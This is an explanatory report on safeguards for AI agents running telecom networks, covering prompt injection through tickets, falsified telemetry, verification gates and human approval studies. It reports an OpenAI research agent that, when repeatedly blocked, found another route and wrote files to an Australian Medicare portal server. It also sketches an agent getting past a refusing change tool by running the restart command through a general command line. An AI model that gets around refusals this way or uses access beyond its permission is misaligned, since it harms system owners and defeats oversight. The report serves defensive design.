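Ericsson therefore recommends several layers of defence, including separate models for trusted and untrusted text. For example, one model without any tools could read a ticket and fill in a form, and a second model with write authority would see only the form. If each field accepts only values from a fixed list, such as the ports in the inventory, the planted sentence never reaches the second model, but it could still cause the first model to enter the wrong port.

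### False measurements

An attacker who can alter telemetry, the measurements and logs that devices send, can misdirect an agent without planting an instruction. If a false error counter makes a healthy port look faulty, an agent can follow its instructions correctly and still move traffic off a good link. A filter that searches for commands would miss this attack because the altered data is only a number. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* accordingly treats compromised evidence and attacks through prompts as separate threats.

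The benchmark results on wrong tickets are a poor guide to the threat of falsified measurements. In FaulT-Bench, a ticket that blamed the wrong device did little harm because the agent could check it against accurate measurements. An attacker who falsifies the measurements removes the evidence needed to catch the mistake. Codex's results in CTBench also showed that a diagnosis can depend heavily on direct evidence. A convincing false reading is worse than missing evidence because it gives the agent a reason to act rather than stop.

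The best protection is to compare readings that a single attacker is unlikely to control at once. If a router reports heavy losses on a port, the equipment at the other end of the link should also be receiving less traffic. Two readings that pass through the same management system are not independent, because anyone who controls that system can alter both.

A carrier can measure the risk from false readings by replaying the same incidents with true and altered readings. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 4 of 100 replays with true readings and 31 of 100 with altered readings. The altered readings add 27 harmful actions. If a cross-check cuts the 31 to 9, it prevents 22 harmful actions. The carrier should also count the sound repairs that the cross-check blocks, because real faults can make measurements disagree too.

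### Agents and tools from several vendors

A carrier that buys agents from several vendors has to know which agent is making a request. If five agents share one account on a router, the router's log cannot show which of them changed a setting. Giving each agent its own identity lets the carrier trace a change to the agent that made it and suspend that agent without stopping the other four.

Identity alone does not solve the problem of delegated requests. Suppose a customer-service agent that can only read network data asks a radio agent to restart a base station. The radio agent has permission to do this, so the base station accepts the command. A planted sentence in a customer's complaint could therefore reach the radio network through two correctly identified agents. To prevent this, a gate can allow only the actions that both agents may take:

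$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{asking}} \cap P_{\text{acting}}$$

Each $P$ is a set of permitted actions, and $\cap$ means the actions in both sets. The restart would fail because the customer-service agent has no permission for it. The rule would also block an overseeing agent that coordinates repairs but has no write tools, so the carrier would have to grant that agent the right to request particular actions.

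Errors can spread in the same way as planted text. In the earlier example of the failing router port, the radio agent suggested with low confidence that the fault was at the sites. If it passed on only "fault at the sites", the next agent might treat a guess as fact. Agents should pass on their evidence and confidence with their conclusions.

Errors in an agent's memory last longer. An agent might store a note that a router's alarms are usually false, and then ignore a real one a month later. Rolling back the network does not remove the note. A carrier should therefore record the source and date of everything an agent stores, so that engineers can delete whatever it learned from a bad source.

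### A shared record of tool trust

A tool can also become unreliable while its identity and permissions stay valid. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026), a proposal from Ericsson employees published in July, gives the example of a tool from vendor B that recommends antenna tilt and transmit power to an agent from vendor A. After a faully model update, the recommendations drift outside the range the carrier has approved. Vendor B notices and restricts the tool to low-risk work in its own systems, but vendor A doesn't find out, and its agent keeps following the advice.

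The proposal would add a record for each tool to 3GPP's network resource model, a standard description of what management systems control. The record would contain the tool's identity and current trust level, and every authorised management system could read it and receive a notice when it changes. It would work as follows:

1. A tool's trust level falls in steps when it breaks policy or makes the network perform worse, and can fall as far as a complete ban.
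2. A restricted tool has to pass through a monitored period before it regains full trust.
3. A fall in trust triggers a review of the tools and agents that depend on it, with a smaller effect at each further step.
4. Software traces which settings and services the tool influenced during a chosen earlier period and lists them for review or rollback.

A standard record would also save work. Separate agreements between every pair of $n$ vendors require $n(n-1)/2$ connections, whereas each vendor has to implement a standard only once. Five vendors would need 10 connections without a standard and 5 implementations with one.

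Sharma and colleagues estimate the damage from a late warning with a simple formula:

$$|B(t)| = |B_0|\,\bigl(1 + r\,(t - t_0)\bigr)$$

Here $|B_0|$ is the number of network elements affected at first, $r$ is how often agents call the tool, and $t - t_0$ is the time since the problem began. If a tool affects 10 cells at first and agents call it six times an hour, 310 cells are affected after five hours. With a notice after one second, the number stays at about 10. The paper calls the formula a lower bound because a change to one cell can also affect the services that use it. But the formula could also overstate the damage, since repeated calls may retune the same 10 cells instead of affecting 300 others.

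In the simulations, standard notices cut the delay from hours to little more than the time it takes to deliver a message, but only once vendor B has noticed and reported the problem. Vendors may be slow to announce that their own product is faulty, so a carrier would still need to monitor the tool's results itself. The shrinking effect in step 3 prevents an endless chain of warnings, but it also has a drawback, because a wrong antenna setting stays just as wrong as it passes from one agent to the next.

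### Agents that make conflicting changes

Two reliable agents can conflict when each does its own job. For example, an energy-saving agent switches off a cell at night, a coverage agent detects the gap and switches the cell back on, and the first agent switches it off again. Least privilege does not prevent this, because both agents need permission to control the cell.

The conflict can be more dangerous when two changes happen at once. Suppose two links connect a town to the core. One agent plans to take the first out of service for repair, while another plans to shut down the second to save energy. Each plan is safe if the other link stays up, but together they disconnect the town.

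Sharma and colleagues point out that 3GPP's specification for closed loops already lets the loops negotiate which one takes precedence over a shared resource. A carrier could also require an agent to reserve the equipment a change depends on, including the backup link, before it acts, so the second agent would have to wait. For the cell that keeps switching on and off, a minimum time between opposing changes would stop the cycle long enough for an engineer to set a priority.

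### The Australian portal

Pearce says carriers should be careful about autonomy, citing an agent that reached an Australian government portal. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) of 24 September, Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. When it was repeatedly blocked, the agent tried other ways to get the information. It reached public and non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to the server.

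Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The company found no evidence that the agent had read personal information, deleted data or kept access for later.

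Security researchers initially doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. This could explain how the agent reached the server, but it less easily explains how the agent made the server carry out its instructions. The documents released in November also show that the agency had confirmed a vulnerability, so the government's account now looks stronger than it did in September.

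The incident shows that an agent may try to get around a refusal even when nobody has told it to break in. In a carrier's network, an agent could do this without exploiting any vulnerability. Suppose a change tool refuses the agent's request to restart a router, but the agent also has a general command-line tool for reading counters. It could run the restart command there.

The incident cannot be used to estimate how often a carrier's agent would do the same. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The research agent also had access to the open internet, whereas a carrier can confine its agent to a few management systems.

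Detection was slow. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, but did not notify the agency until 10 September. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for incidents of this kind. A carrier could similarly miss an agent that misuses a valid account if its security team looks only for intruders and its engineers look only for faults.

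### Least privilege and limits outside the model

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. For example, an agent might get a tool that reads error counters instead of a command line that accepts any command. The device or its controller should also enforce the limit, in case the agent finds another route to the device. If an agent can write and run its own scripts, they need to run in an isolated environment, or they could reach systems that the agent's tools do not cover.

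A guard made of ordinary code can then limit what the agent does with its permissions, for example by allowing it to restart only one base station in an area at a time. The limit applies whether the agent is following a planted instruction, responding to a false reading or overreaching on its own. *6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) proposes a similar boundary for future networks, in which every action passes through an interface that enforces policy. Its experiments compare models' accuracy, speed and memory use, but do not test how well the boundary withstands an attack. A guard also cannot determine whether the one restart it allows is necessary.

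Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), recommends explicit limits on what agents may plan and execute, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and a way to halt agents. It published this advice on 24 July, after the portal incident but before OpenAI had told the government about the incident. An alert for repeated refusals would be useful to a carrier, because they can be a sign that an agent is looking for another way in. To halt the agent, the carrier should revoke its credentials on the devices and cancel any commands still waiting to run. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because it depends on the same model that has just ignored a refusal.

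## How can a change be checked before and after it reaches the network?

A carrier can test a proposed change in several ways before it reaches the network, then watch the result and undo the change if something goes wrong. In an April 2026 test, one set of checks stopped 94% of faulty changes, but the results imply that it also blocked more than half of the sound ones. Undoing a change is the last safeguard, but it can fail in the worst cases because a bad change may cut engineers off from the routers they need to repair.

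### One route filter, seven gates

Suppose a carrier connects a business customer's network to the internet through two border routers, A and B. The customer's equipment uses BGP to announce the addresses it can reach, and it has started announcing some that belong to other networks. An engineer asks an agent to make the carrier accept only the customer's own routes. The agent drafts a route filter for A and B that accepts the customer's announcements for 198.51.100.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24, two blocks of 256 addresses each, and rejects all its others.

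| Gate | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and data model | A block ending in /42, which is impossible in this address format | A valid but wrong block, such as 203.0.112.0/24 |
| Policy | A filter that does not end by rejecting everything else | A correct rule that an older rule overrides |
| Formal verification | Either of those mistakes, if it makes the customer's addresses unreachable | A link that has too little capacity for the traffic |
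| Digital twin | Router software that handles the filter in an unexpected way | A fault that appears only at the size of the real network |
| Staged rollout | A fault that shows as soon as A has the new filter | A fault that B hides while it still has the old one |
| Monitoring | A sudden fall in routes or traffic | A fault that nobody measures |
| Rollback | Lasting damage from a change that the other gates missed | A change that cuts off the router itself |

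An engineer's approval can be a further gate before the rollout.

### Syntax and policy

The syntax gate checks the draft against the device's data model, so it catches only errors of form. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), a language model wrote configurations in YANG and a program checked their form. With that check alone, none of the configurations did what the user wanted, because the model had no access to the network's state and invented details. Accuracy rose to 46% when the model could look up that state, and to 77% when it received the state in plain language. These percentages match 6 and 10 out of 13 cases, so the sample may have been very small.

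The policy gate applies the carrier's own rules. For example, A and B must have the same filter, and no filter may accept a route that covers every address on the internet. Another rule could check each block against a register of address holders, which would catch 203.0.112.0/24 if the register is up to date. These rules are quick to run and easy to audit, but they check only the text of the change and don't predict where traffic will go.

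### How a verifier computes reachability

Formal network verification uses mathematics to prove that a network has a stated property, such as "every customer can reach the internet". *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes two forms. Data-plane verification examines how routers forward traffic. Control-plane verification works out that forwarding from the configuration files, so a carrier can check a change before applying it.

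Batfish, a widely used open-source verifier, works roughly as follows:

1. It reads the configuration of every router, including the proposed filter, and translates each vendor's language into a common model.
2. It simulates the exchange of routes. Each router announces its routes, the filters remove some of them, and each neighbour picks the best of the rest. This repeats until nothing changes.
3. It uses the result to build each router's forwarding table, which lists the port for each destination.
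4. It follows packets through these tables to see which ones arrive.

Testing packets one at a time would be hopeless. The addresses, port numbers and protocol field in a packet take up 104 bits, which allows about $2 \times 10^{31}$ combinations. Batfish therefore follows whole sets of packets at once. At each port, it calculates

$$P_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{in}} \cap F \cap A$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ is the set of packets that reach the router, $F$ is the set its table sends to that port, and $A$ is the set the port's access rules allow. The symbol $\cap$ means the packets that are in all three sets. If the agent has typed 203.0.112.0/24 by mistake, A and B reject the customer's route to 203.0.113.0/24. No table then leads to the customer for those 256 addresses, the set of packets that arrive is empty, and Batfish can give an example of a packet that fails.

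Batfish can also compare the network before and after a change and list every difference in reachability. This is useful for checking a filter, because most of the damage a filter could do is outside the two blocks the engineer was thinking about.

The proof covers only the properties that someone has written down, and it is only as accurate as its model of the routers. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*, had to extend Batfish's support for IPv6 (the newer internet address format) and several routing features before using it. Batfish also does not account for traffic volumes, so a filter that moves all of the customer's traffic onto a link too small for it would pass. Batfish examines the network after the routes have settled, but *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* identifies avoiding disruption during the change as the harder problem.

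### What a verifier adds to a language model

In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 alone made serious errors in topology, syntax and meaning. They then sent a verifier's error messages back to the model automatically and obtained verified configurations, though a person still had to step in. This happened about once for every ten automatic corrections when the task was to translate a Cisco configuration for a Juniper router, and about once for every six when it was to set a routing policy across several routers.

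Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, measured the effect on newer models. They gave agents 231 broken networks, the largest with 754 devices and 200,000 lines of configuration. The faults changed less than 1% of the lines on average, yet disrupted up to half of the properties that the network should have. Each agent could read files, edit a copy and, in half of the comparison, run Batfish as it worked. The harm that an agent did is the regression rate:

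$$\text{regression} = \frac{\text{broken}}{\text{fixed} + \text{unfixed} + \text{broken}}$$

"Broken" counts the properties that held before the agent's edits but failed after them. The other two terms count the properties that already failed before the edits. The fix score divides "fixed" by the same denominator.

| Model | Batfish available during the work | Fix score | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
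| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

The verifier cut harm by about 70% for GPT-5 mini and by half for Qwen, but did little to improve repairs. GPT-5 mini fixed less with it, which Asadli and colleagues attribute to more cautious editing. Both models are small, and stronger ones would probably repair more.

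These conditions favored the agents, because Batfish tested their drafts against the same properties that decided the final score. A carrier's list of properties will rarely be that complete. Even with this advantage, the agents submitted some changes that broke working properties, because nothing forced them to act on the verifier's report and their work counted as submitted when they ran out of steps. A carrier should therefore run the verifier again after the agent has finished and reject any change that breaks a listed property. This would bring the regression rate on those properties to zero, but it would not make the agent better at finding the repair.

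### A trial on a digital twin

A carrier can try a change on a digital twin, which is a model of the network, before making it on the real one. Auge and colleagues rank the types of twin by how closely they match the real network. Mathematical models such as Batfish cover large networks but leave out a lot. Simulations also model traffic. Emulations run the vendors' own router software and can reveal its quirks, but they need much more computing power. A physical copy is the closest match but can usually include only a small part of the network.

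*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes how an agent can test a draft configuration in an emulated network. The emulation software builds the network, applies the draft and tests the ports, the connections between neighbouring routers and whether chosen destinations can be reached. It returns a pass or fail with a report, which the agent uses to revise the draft. After a failure, the software rebuilds the network from scratch so that leftovers from one attempt can't affect the next.

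Aether, from Cisco and the Swiss carrier Swisscom, uses agents to check a change and leaves the change itself to a person or another system. The agents, built on GPT-4o, read the purpose of the change, write a test plan and run it on a digital twin that combines Batfish with traffic simulation. The team tested Aether on eight kinds of change, each in a correct and a faulty version, with several wordings and ten runs of each combination.

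Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes, and 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty. Since the experiment used equal numbers of sound and faulty changes, Aether must also have blocked about 55% of the sound ones. This would be a serious problem in daily use. If 148 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, Aether would block about 139 of those and some 470 sound ones, so more than three in four blocked changes would be sound. Many of the false alarms came from tests that needed data the twin did not have, so better data could reduce their number.

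Aether did worst on a fault in a backup path, where it caught only 60% of the faulty versions. Such a fault has no effect until the main path fails. A mistake in the route filter could stay hidden in the same way if the agent makes it only on B while most traffic goes through A.

The team also replayed two real incidents on a 25-router laboratory copy of a carrier's network. In one, a change had caused half of the traffic flows to vanish at a new router, so a simple connection test would have passed half the time. Aether rejected the faulty change in every run of both incidents, taking about six minutes each time. Two incidents are a small sample, but they are better evidence than invented cases because these changes had got past the carrier's normal checks.

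A twin also goes out of date. *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026) compares agents that rely on simulated data alone with agents whose twin is regularly updated with live measurements from a fibre network. It rates the updated twins as more faithful, with errors of less than one decibel in predicted signal quality. Similarly, if a border router's twin holds a few hundred routes and the real router holds a million, the twin won't show what happens when the router runs out of memory.

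### Staged rollout and monitoring

After these tests, the carrier can install the filter on A and leave B unchanged. This limits the damage from a bad filter but can also hide the error. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 203.0.113.0/24. The customer's traffic moves to B, which still has the old filter, and nobody notices a problem. When B gets the new filter an hour later, the addresses become unreachable from the internet.

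The carrier therefore has to measure the right things at each stage and set the thresholds before the rollout starts. For this filter, A should accept exactly two routes from the customer. If it accepts one or three, the rollout should stop, even if every customer is online. The carrier can also compare A's traffic with the same hour a week earlier and watch the router's memory and processor load. Traffic alone is a weak signal at three in the morning, because a block of office addresses may carry almost nothing until people arrive for work.

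Staging also works poorly for mistakes that spread. A wrong antenna setting stays at one site, but a router passes bad routes to its neighbours, which pass them on.

### Rollback and the Rogers outage

Rollback needs a record of the previous state, a procedure for restoring it and a working path to the device. The Canadian carrier Rogers lost that path on 8 July 2022, in an outage that left more than 12 million customers without service and lasted about 26 hours. The official review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), describes a mistake very similar to the one in the route-filter example.

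Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., to tidy up the configuration, its staff deleted a filter from a distribution router, which sits between the access networks and the core. The filter had kept the internet's full list of routes out of OSPF, the protocol Rogers used inside its own network. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes. By 4:58, the routes had exceeded the memory of all the core routers, which had no limit on how many they would accept.

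Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high-risk. Its risk algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for the sixth phase because the earlier phases had gone well, so the change needed no laboratory test or senior approval. In a staged rollout, each stage repeats the same change on more equipment, so early success is evidence that later stages will work. Rogers' phases were different changes, so success with one was little evidence that the next would work. People could similarly trust an agent with harder changes because it had a good record on easy ones.

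Engineers then found that the network they used to manage the routers depended on the core that had failed. They could not read the error logs, and many could not phone each other because they were Rogers customers too. The company had to send people to the sites, along with SIM cards from other carriers. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so staff did not know which one to undo. Technicians concentrated on the core routers at first. Finding the cause took about 14 hours.

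Many routers can undo a change automatically if the engineer does not confirm it within a set time. This works even when engineers cannot reach the router, but Rogers had not switched the feature on. Xona Partners consider it unclear whether the feature would have helped on the distribution routers. Once someone confirms a change, the router no longer undoes it automatically, and restoring the filter might not have brought back core routers that had already crashed.

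The earlier checks were more likely to catch the problem. A policy rule could have treated any change to the routes entering OSPF as high-risk. A verifier could have shown that internet routes would spread into the core, if someone had written a property forbidding that. A laboratory copy of the network with a realistic number of routes would probably have crashed too.

During its recovery, Rogers let phones back onto the network gradually, a lesson from its April 2021 outage. This avoided the kind of rush of registrations that later prolonged AT&T's outage. Rogers has since added limits on routes, a separate management network and connections from other providers. In its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator, accepted that these measures had addressed the cause, but required a further report by July 2025 on whether they were still working.

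If an agent reaches the routers over the network it is changing and a change takes that network down, the agent and the engineers would lose their logs and tools at the same time. A carrier needs a separate path to the routers for both, a rollback timer on each device, and a limit on how many changes an agent may make in one night.

### How many wrong changes get through?

Suppose that 14.8% of proposals are wrong and that the gates together catch 99% of those. The 14.8% is an assumption, which counts every task that the best agent failed in the earlier configuration tests as a wrong proposal. The number of wrong changes per 1,000 proposals that still reach the network is

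$$1{,}000 \times 0.148 \times (1 - 0.99) \approx 1.5$$

With Aether's detection rate of 94% in place of 99%, it would be about 9.

The calculation no longer holds if the agent and the written specification contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose the business customer also connects a small hospital and announces the hospital's block, 192.0.2.0/24, on its behalf. The engineer asked for "the customer's own routes" and meant to include the hospital. The agent reads "own" narrowly, leaves the block out of the filter, and writes a specification under which A and B accept only two blocks. The filter has valid syntax and follows policy. Batfish proves that it meets the specification, the twin behaves as predicted, and A accepts exactly two routes. The change therefore passes every gate, even though it takes the hospital offline.

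If a share $s$ of the wrong proposals has this problem and the gates catch a share $c$ of the others, the share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through is

$$0.148 \times \bigl(s + (1 - s)(1 - c)\bigr)$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $c = 0.99$, this gives 8.8 wrong changes per 1,000 proposals, about six times as many as before. Improving the gates from 99% to 99.9% would barely help, because they cannot detect most of the remaining errors. Nobody has measured $s$ for carriers' networks, so the 5% is only an illustration.

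*LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) offers a partial remedy. In its system, a language model helps write both the filter rule and the specification, so this problem can still occur. The system therefore shows the user example routes whose treatment depends on how the request is interpreted, and the user picks the correct result. Here the system could have an engineer decide whether the routers should keep accepting 192.0.2.0/24, which is much easier than reviewing a formal specification.

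Another option is to extract the specification from the working network, as Asadli and colleagues did for their benchmark. That specification would include the hospital's connection, so the filter would fail the test. But it would also include the unwanted routes the engineer is trying to remove. Someone who knows the customer still has to decide which differences are intended.

### Checks that expire

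The result of a check can also become outdated before the change is made. Suppose the carrier approves the work on A at 1:00 because B can carry all the traffic, but B's link fails at 2:30, just before the work begins. Installing the filter is no longer safe, even though the filter itself hasn't changed.

In a survey from September 2026, Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, conclude that current designs lack a general way to catch this while the network is running. A digital twin can predict what an action would do, but does not decide whether the action should go ahead under present conditions. Radio controllers mostly rely on fixed rules when the applications they run conflict. Belter and Głąbowski propose a separate layer that stores each decision $d$ with the assumptions behind it and tests them again over time:

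$$\text{Valid}(d, t) = \bigl(S(t) \models \alpha\bigr) \ \wedge\ \bigl(D(t) \approx \delta\bigr)$$

$S(t)$ is the state of the network at time $t$, and $\alpha$ is the set of assumptions it must satisfy, such as "B's link is working". $D(t)$ describes what the decision depends on, including other systems' actions, and must stay close to the original situation $\delta$. The symbol $\wedge$ means both conditions must hold. If either fails, the layer can modify, delay or reject the action, or roll it back if it has already happened.

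This is a design without experiments, and its hardest part is finding $\alpha$, because a language model cannot be relied on to list everything its plan depends on. Belter and Głąbowski would combine the carrier's fixed rules with a record of the network's state when the agent made its decision, and check again after any relevant change. The carrier would have to decide which changes are relevant. If it counts every change in traffic, nothing will ever go ahead, but it may miss the failure of B if it counts too few.

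### When full verification takes too long

A border router can wait six minutes for a test. The fast radio loops have a second at most, and the check gets only part of that time:

$$T_{\text{check}} \leq T_{\text{loop}} - T_{\text{decision}} - T_{\text{action}}$$

If a loop must finish within 100 milliseconds, and the decision takes 60 and carrying it out takes 15, then 25 milliseconds are left for the check. Aether's six minutes is about 14,000 times that. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running simple checks before the action and deeper analysis in parallel with it. That analysis can improve later decisions, but it finishes too late to stop the action it examines.

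A different solution is to keep the language model out of the fast loop. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic agents*, let a model tune a simple controller that assigns radio capacity on a 5G test network. The controller follows a fixed formula:

$$B_{\text{new}} = B_{\text{current}} + K\,(R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{current}})$$

$B$ is the number of capacity blocks a service receives, $R$ is its data rate, and $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts. The model changes only $K$. The loop ran in 82 milliseconds with small language models. In a separate task where agents negotiated shares of the network, giving the model a range calculated by an optimiser cut its errors by up to a factor of five.

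This arrangement lets a carrier do the slow verification in advance. In the simplest case, each extra block adds $g$ megabits per second, and every step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - gK$. The error shrinks only if $K$ is between 0 and $2/g$. For $g = 0.5$, a single line of code can reject any $K$ of 4 or more almost instantly. But $g$ depends on the radio signal. If the signal improves and $g$ rises to 1, $K = 3$, which was safe before, doubles the error at every step. The carrier should therefore set the limit for the largest $g$ it expects, even though the controller will then react more slowly when the signal is poor.

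## When should a person approve an agent's action, and does approval work?

A person's approval is most useful when a mistake could cut off many users and the action can wait a few minutes. But in two experiments from 2026, reviewers approved between 24% and 86% of the dangerous requests they saw. Neither experiment tested network engineers.

### Approve, supervise or review later

Human oversight of an agent can take three forms. With approval, the agent waits for an engineer to approve each action before taking it. With supervision, the agent acts while an engineer watches and can stop it. With later review, engineers check the records, undo bad changes and reduce the agent's authority if necessary.

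Supervision requires a reliable way to stop the agent. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026), a now-expired proposal from the networking company Arrcus, calls for both an emergency stop and a pause. The emergency stop shuts the agent down. The pause halts its changes but keeps monitoring and alerts running, which is useful during planned maintenance. An agent that cannot reach any engineer must also stop making changes.

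People may shift from approving each action to supervising the agent without being told to. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. A programmer can often undo a mistake by restoring the previous version of a file, but a network engineer may have only minutes to prevent an outage, as when AT&T's network failed in three minutes.

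### Three changes, three kinds of oversight

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. A carrier also has to consider how long an action can wait.

| Action | Users a mistake would reach | Time to undo | Time available | Oversight |
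|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust capacity at one radio site during a parade | The crowd near that site | Seconds | About a minute | Later review |
| Move traffic from a failing port to a backup port | Customers of six radio sites | Seconds, if the router stays reachable | A few minutes | Supervision |
| Delete a route filter on a distribution router | Possibly every customer | Hours, if engineers lose access | Days | Approval |

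The parade adjustment resembles what Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian does, and the carrier describes no approval step for that system. For the failing port, the agent could announce its plan and go ahead after two minutes unless the engineer on duty objects.

Deleting the route filter brought down Rogers's network. The deletion was part of a planned upgrade, so waiting a day for a careful review would have done little harm. Smith and Palin would not let an agent change a route filter even with approval. This is a sensible limit for a new agent, which could still draft the change for an engineer to make.

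Some actions affect many users, are hard to undo and must happen within seconds. Nobody can approve them in time, so the carrier has to set rules beforehand for whether to allow them. AT&T's protection mode followed such a rule and disconnected every phone, so a carrier should test these rules as thoroughly as it tests the agent.

Sorting actions by risk can also go wrong. Smith and Palin rate an action by how disruptive and lasting its effects are. They rate resetting a connection between two routers as medium risk, although the connection could serve one office or a whole city. Their default settings let an agent take medium-risk actions without approval.

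### The July 2026 Internet-Draft

Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, describe a system built around approval. Their text is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. They wrote it for discussion in a research group, and it expires on 2 January 2027 unless they renew it. The system works as follows:

1. A telemetry module collects measurements and adds descriptions from data models and manuals, so that the language model can interpret them.
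2. An agent created for one task retrieves relevant documents, calls tools and drafts a configuration.
3. Software checks the draft against the YANG data model and the agent's permissions. If the draft fails, the agent gets feedback and can try again.
4. An engineer reviews the draft and can approve, modify, reject or defer it.
5. The existing management system carries out the approved change.

The engineer sees the proposed configuration, the main reasons for it, a confidence score (for example, from 0 to 100) and a warning if data are missing. The system can also predict what will happen if nobody acts, such as a rise in packet loss, which helps her decide whether she has time to ask for more evidence.

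The system records the input data, the retrieved documents, the choice of model and the output. It also records the agent's identity, the time, the engineer's decision, the command finally executed and the risk level. The sample data model in the appendix has no fields for the evidence or the risk level and no option to defer, so a carrier that copied it would omit much of what the main text requires.

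Cui and colleagues acknowledge that confidence scores alone are insufficient, and they list automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as an open problem. Yet their risk level includes the confidence score and how often past changes were rolled back. High confidence and few rollbacks could therefore give a dangerous change a low risk rating, which is the mistake Rogers made. A carrier could avoid this by letting these two factors raise a rating but never lower it.

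### Do reviewers catch bad requests?

How well approval works depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each person used one of four screens and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into an ordinary-looking file, then asks to send that file.

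| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. A carrier should still state the effect of a change, such as "these 256 addresses will become unreachable", because an engineer can easily miss it in a list of commands.

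Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports worse results from programming. The company put a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live network.

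Network engineers would also see few bad requests if the earlier gates worked well. With gates that stop 94% of wrong changes, perhaps one or two in every 100 remaining requests would be wrong, compared with half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. After dozens of correct changes, an engineer may stop expecting a wrong one.

Standing permission rules do not necessarily help people block excessive actions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Those who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among those who first set rules. This second group mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some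 of these actions, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, were harmless and perhaps welcome. But a carrier that sets most of its rules to "ask" still has to decide on those actions when the prompts appear.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

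Other medical results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a mistake after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice. Network engineers may therefore do better than the volunteers and testers, though the radiologists' results show that expertise alone is not enough to prevent automation bias.

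There is little evidence from operations. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura, 2026), 105 engineers used a chatbot that could control devices on a demonstration network. They rated its helpfulness positively in 68.1% of evaluations, but the study did not measure how often they accepted a wrong command. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in a cloud system, the six engineers interviewed said they check each suggested command before running it. This is their own account of how they use a tool from their own organisation.

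Careful checking also depends on good evidence. In *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a model named the right cause of one fault in all five runs but cited the wrong evidence every time. An engineer following the citations would have looked at the wrong part of the system.

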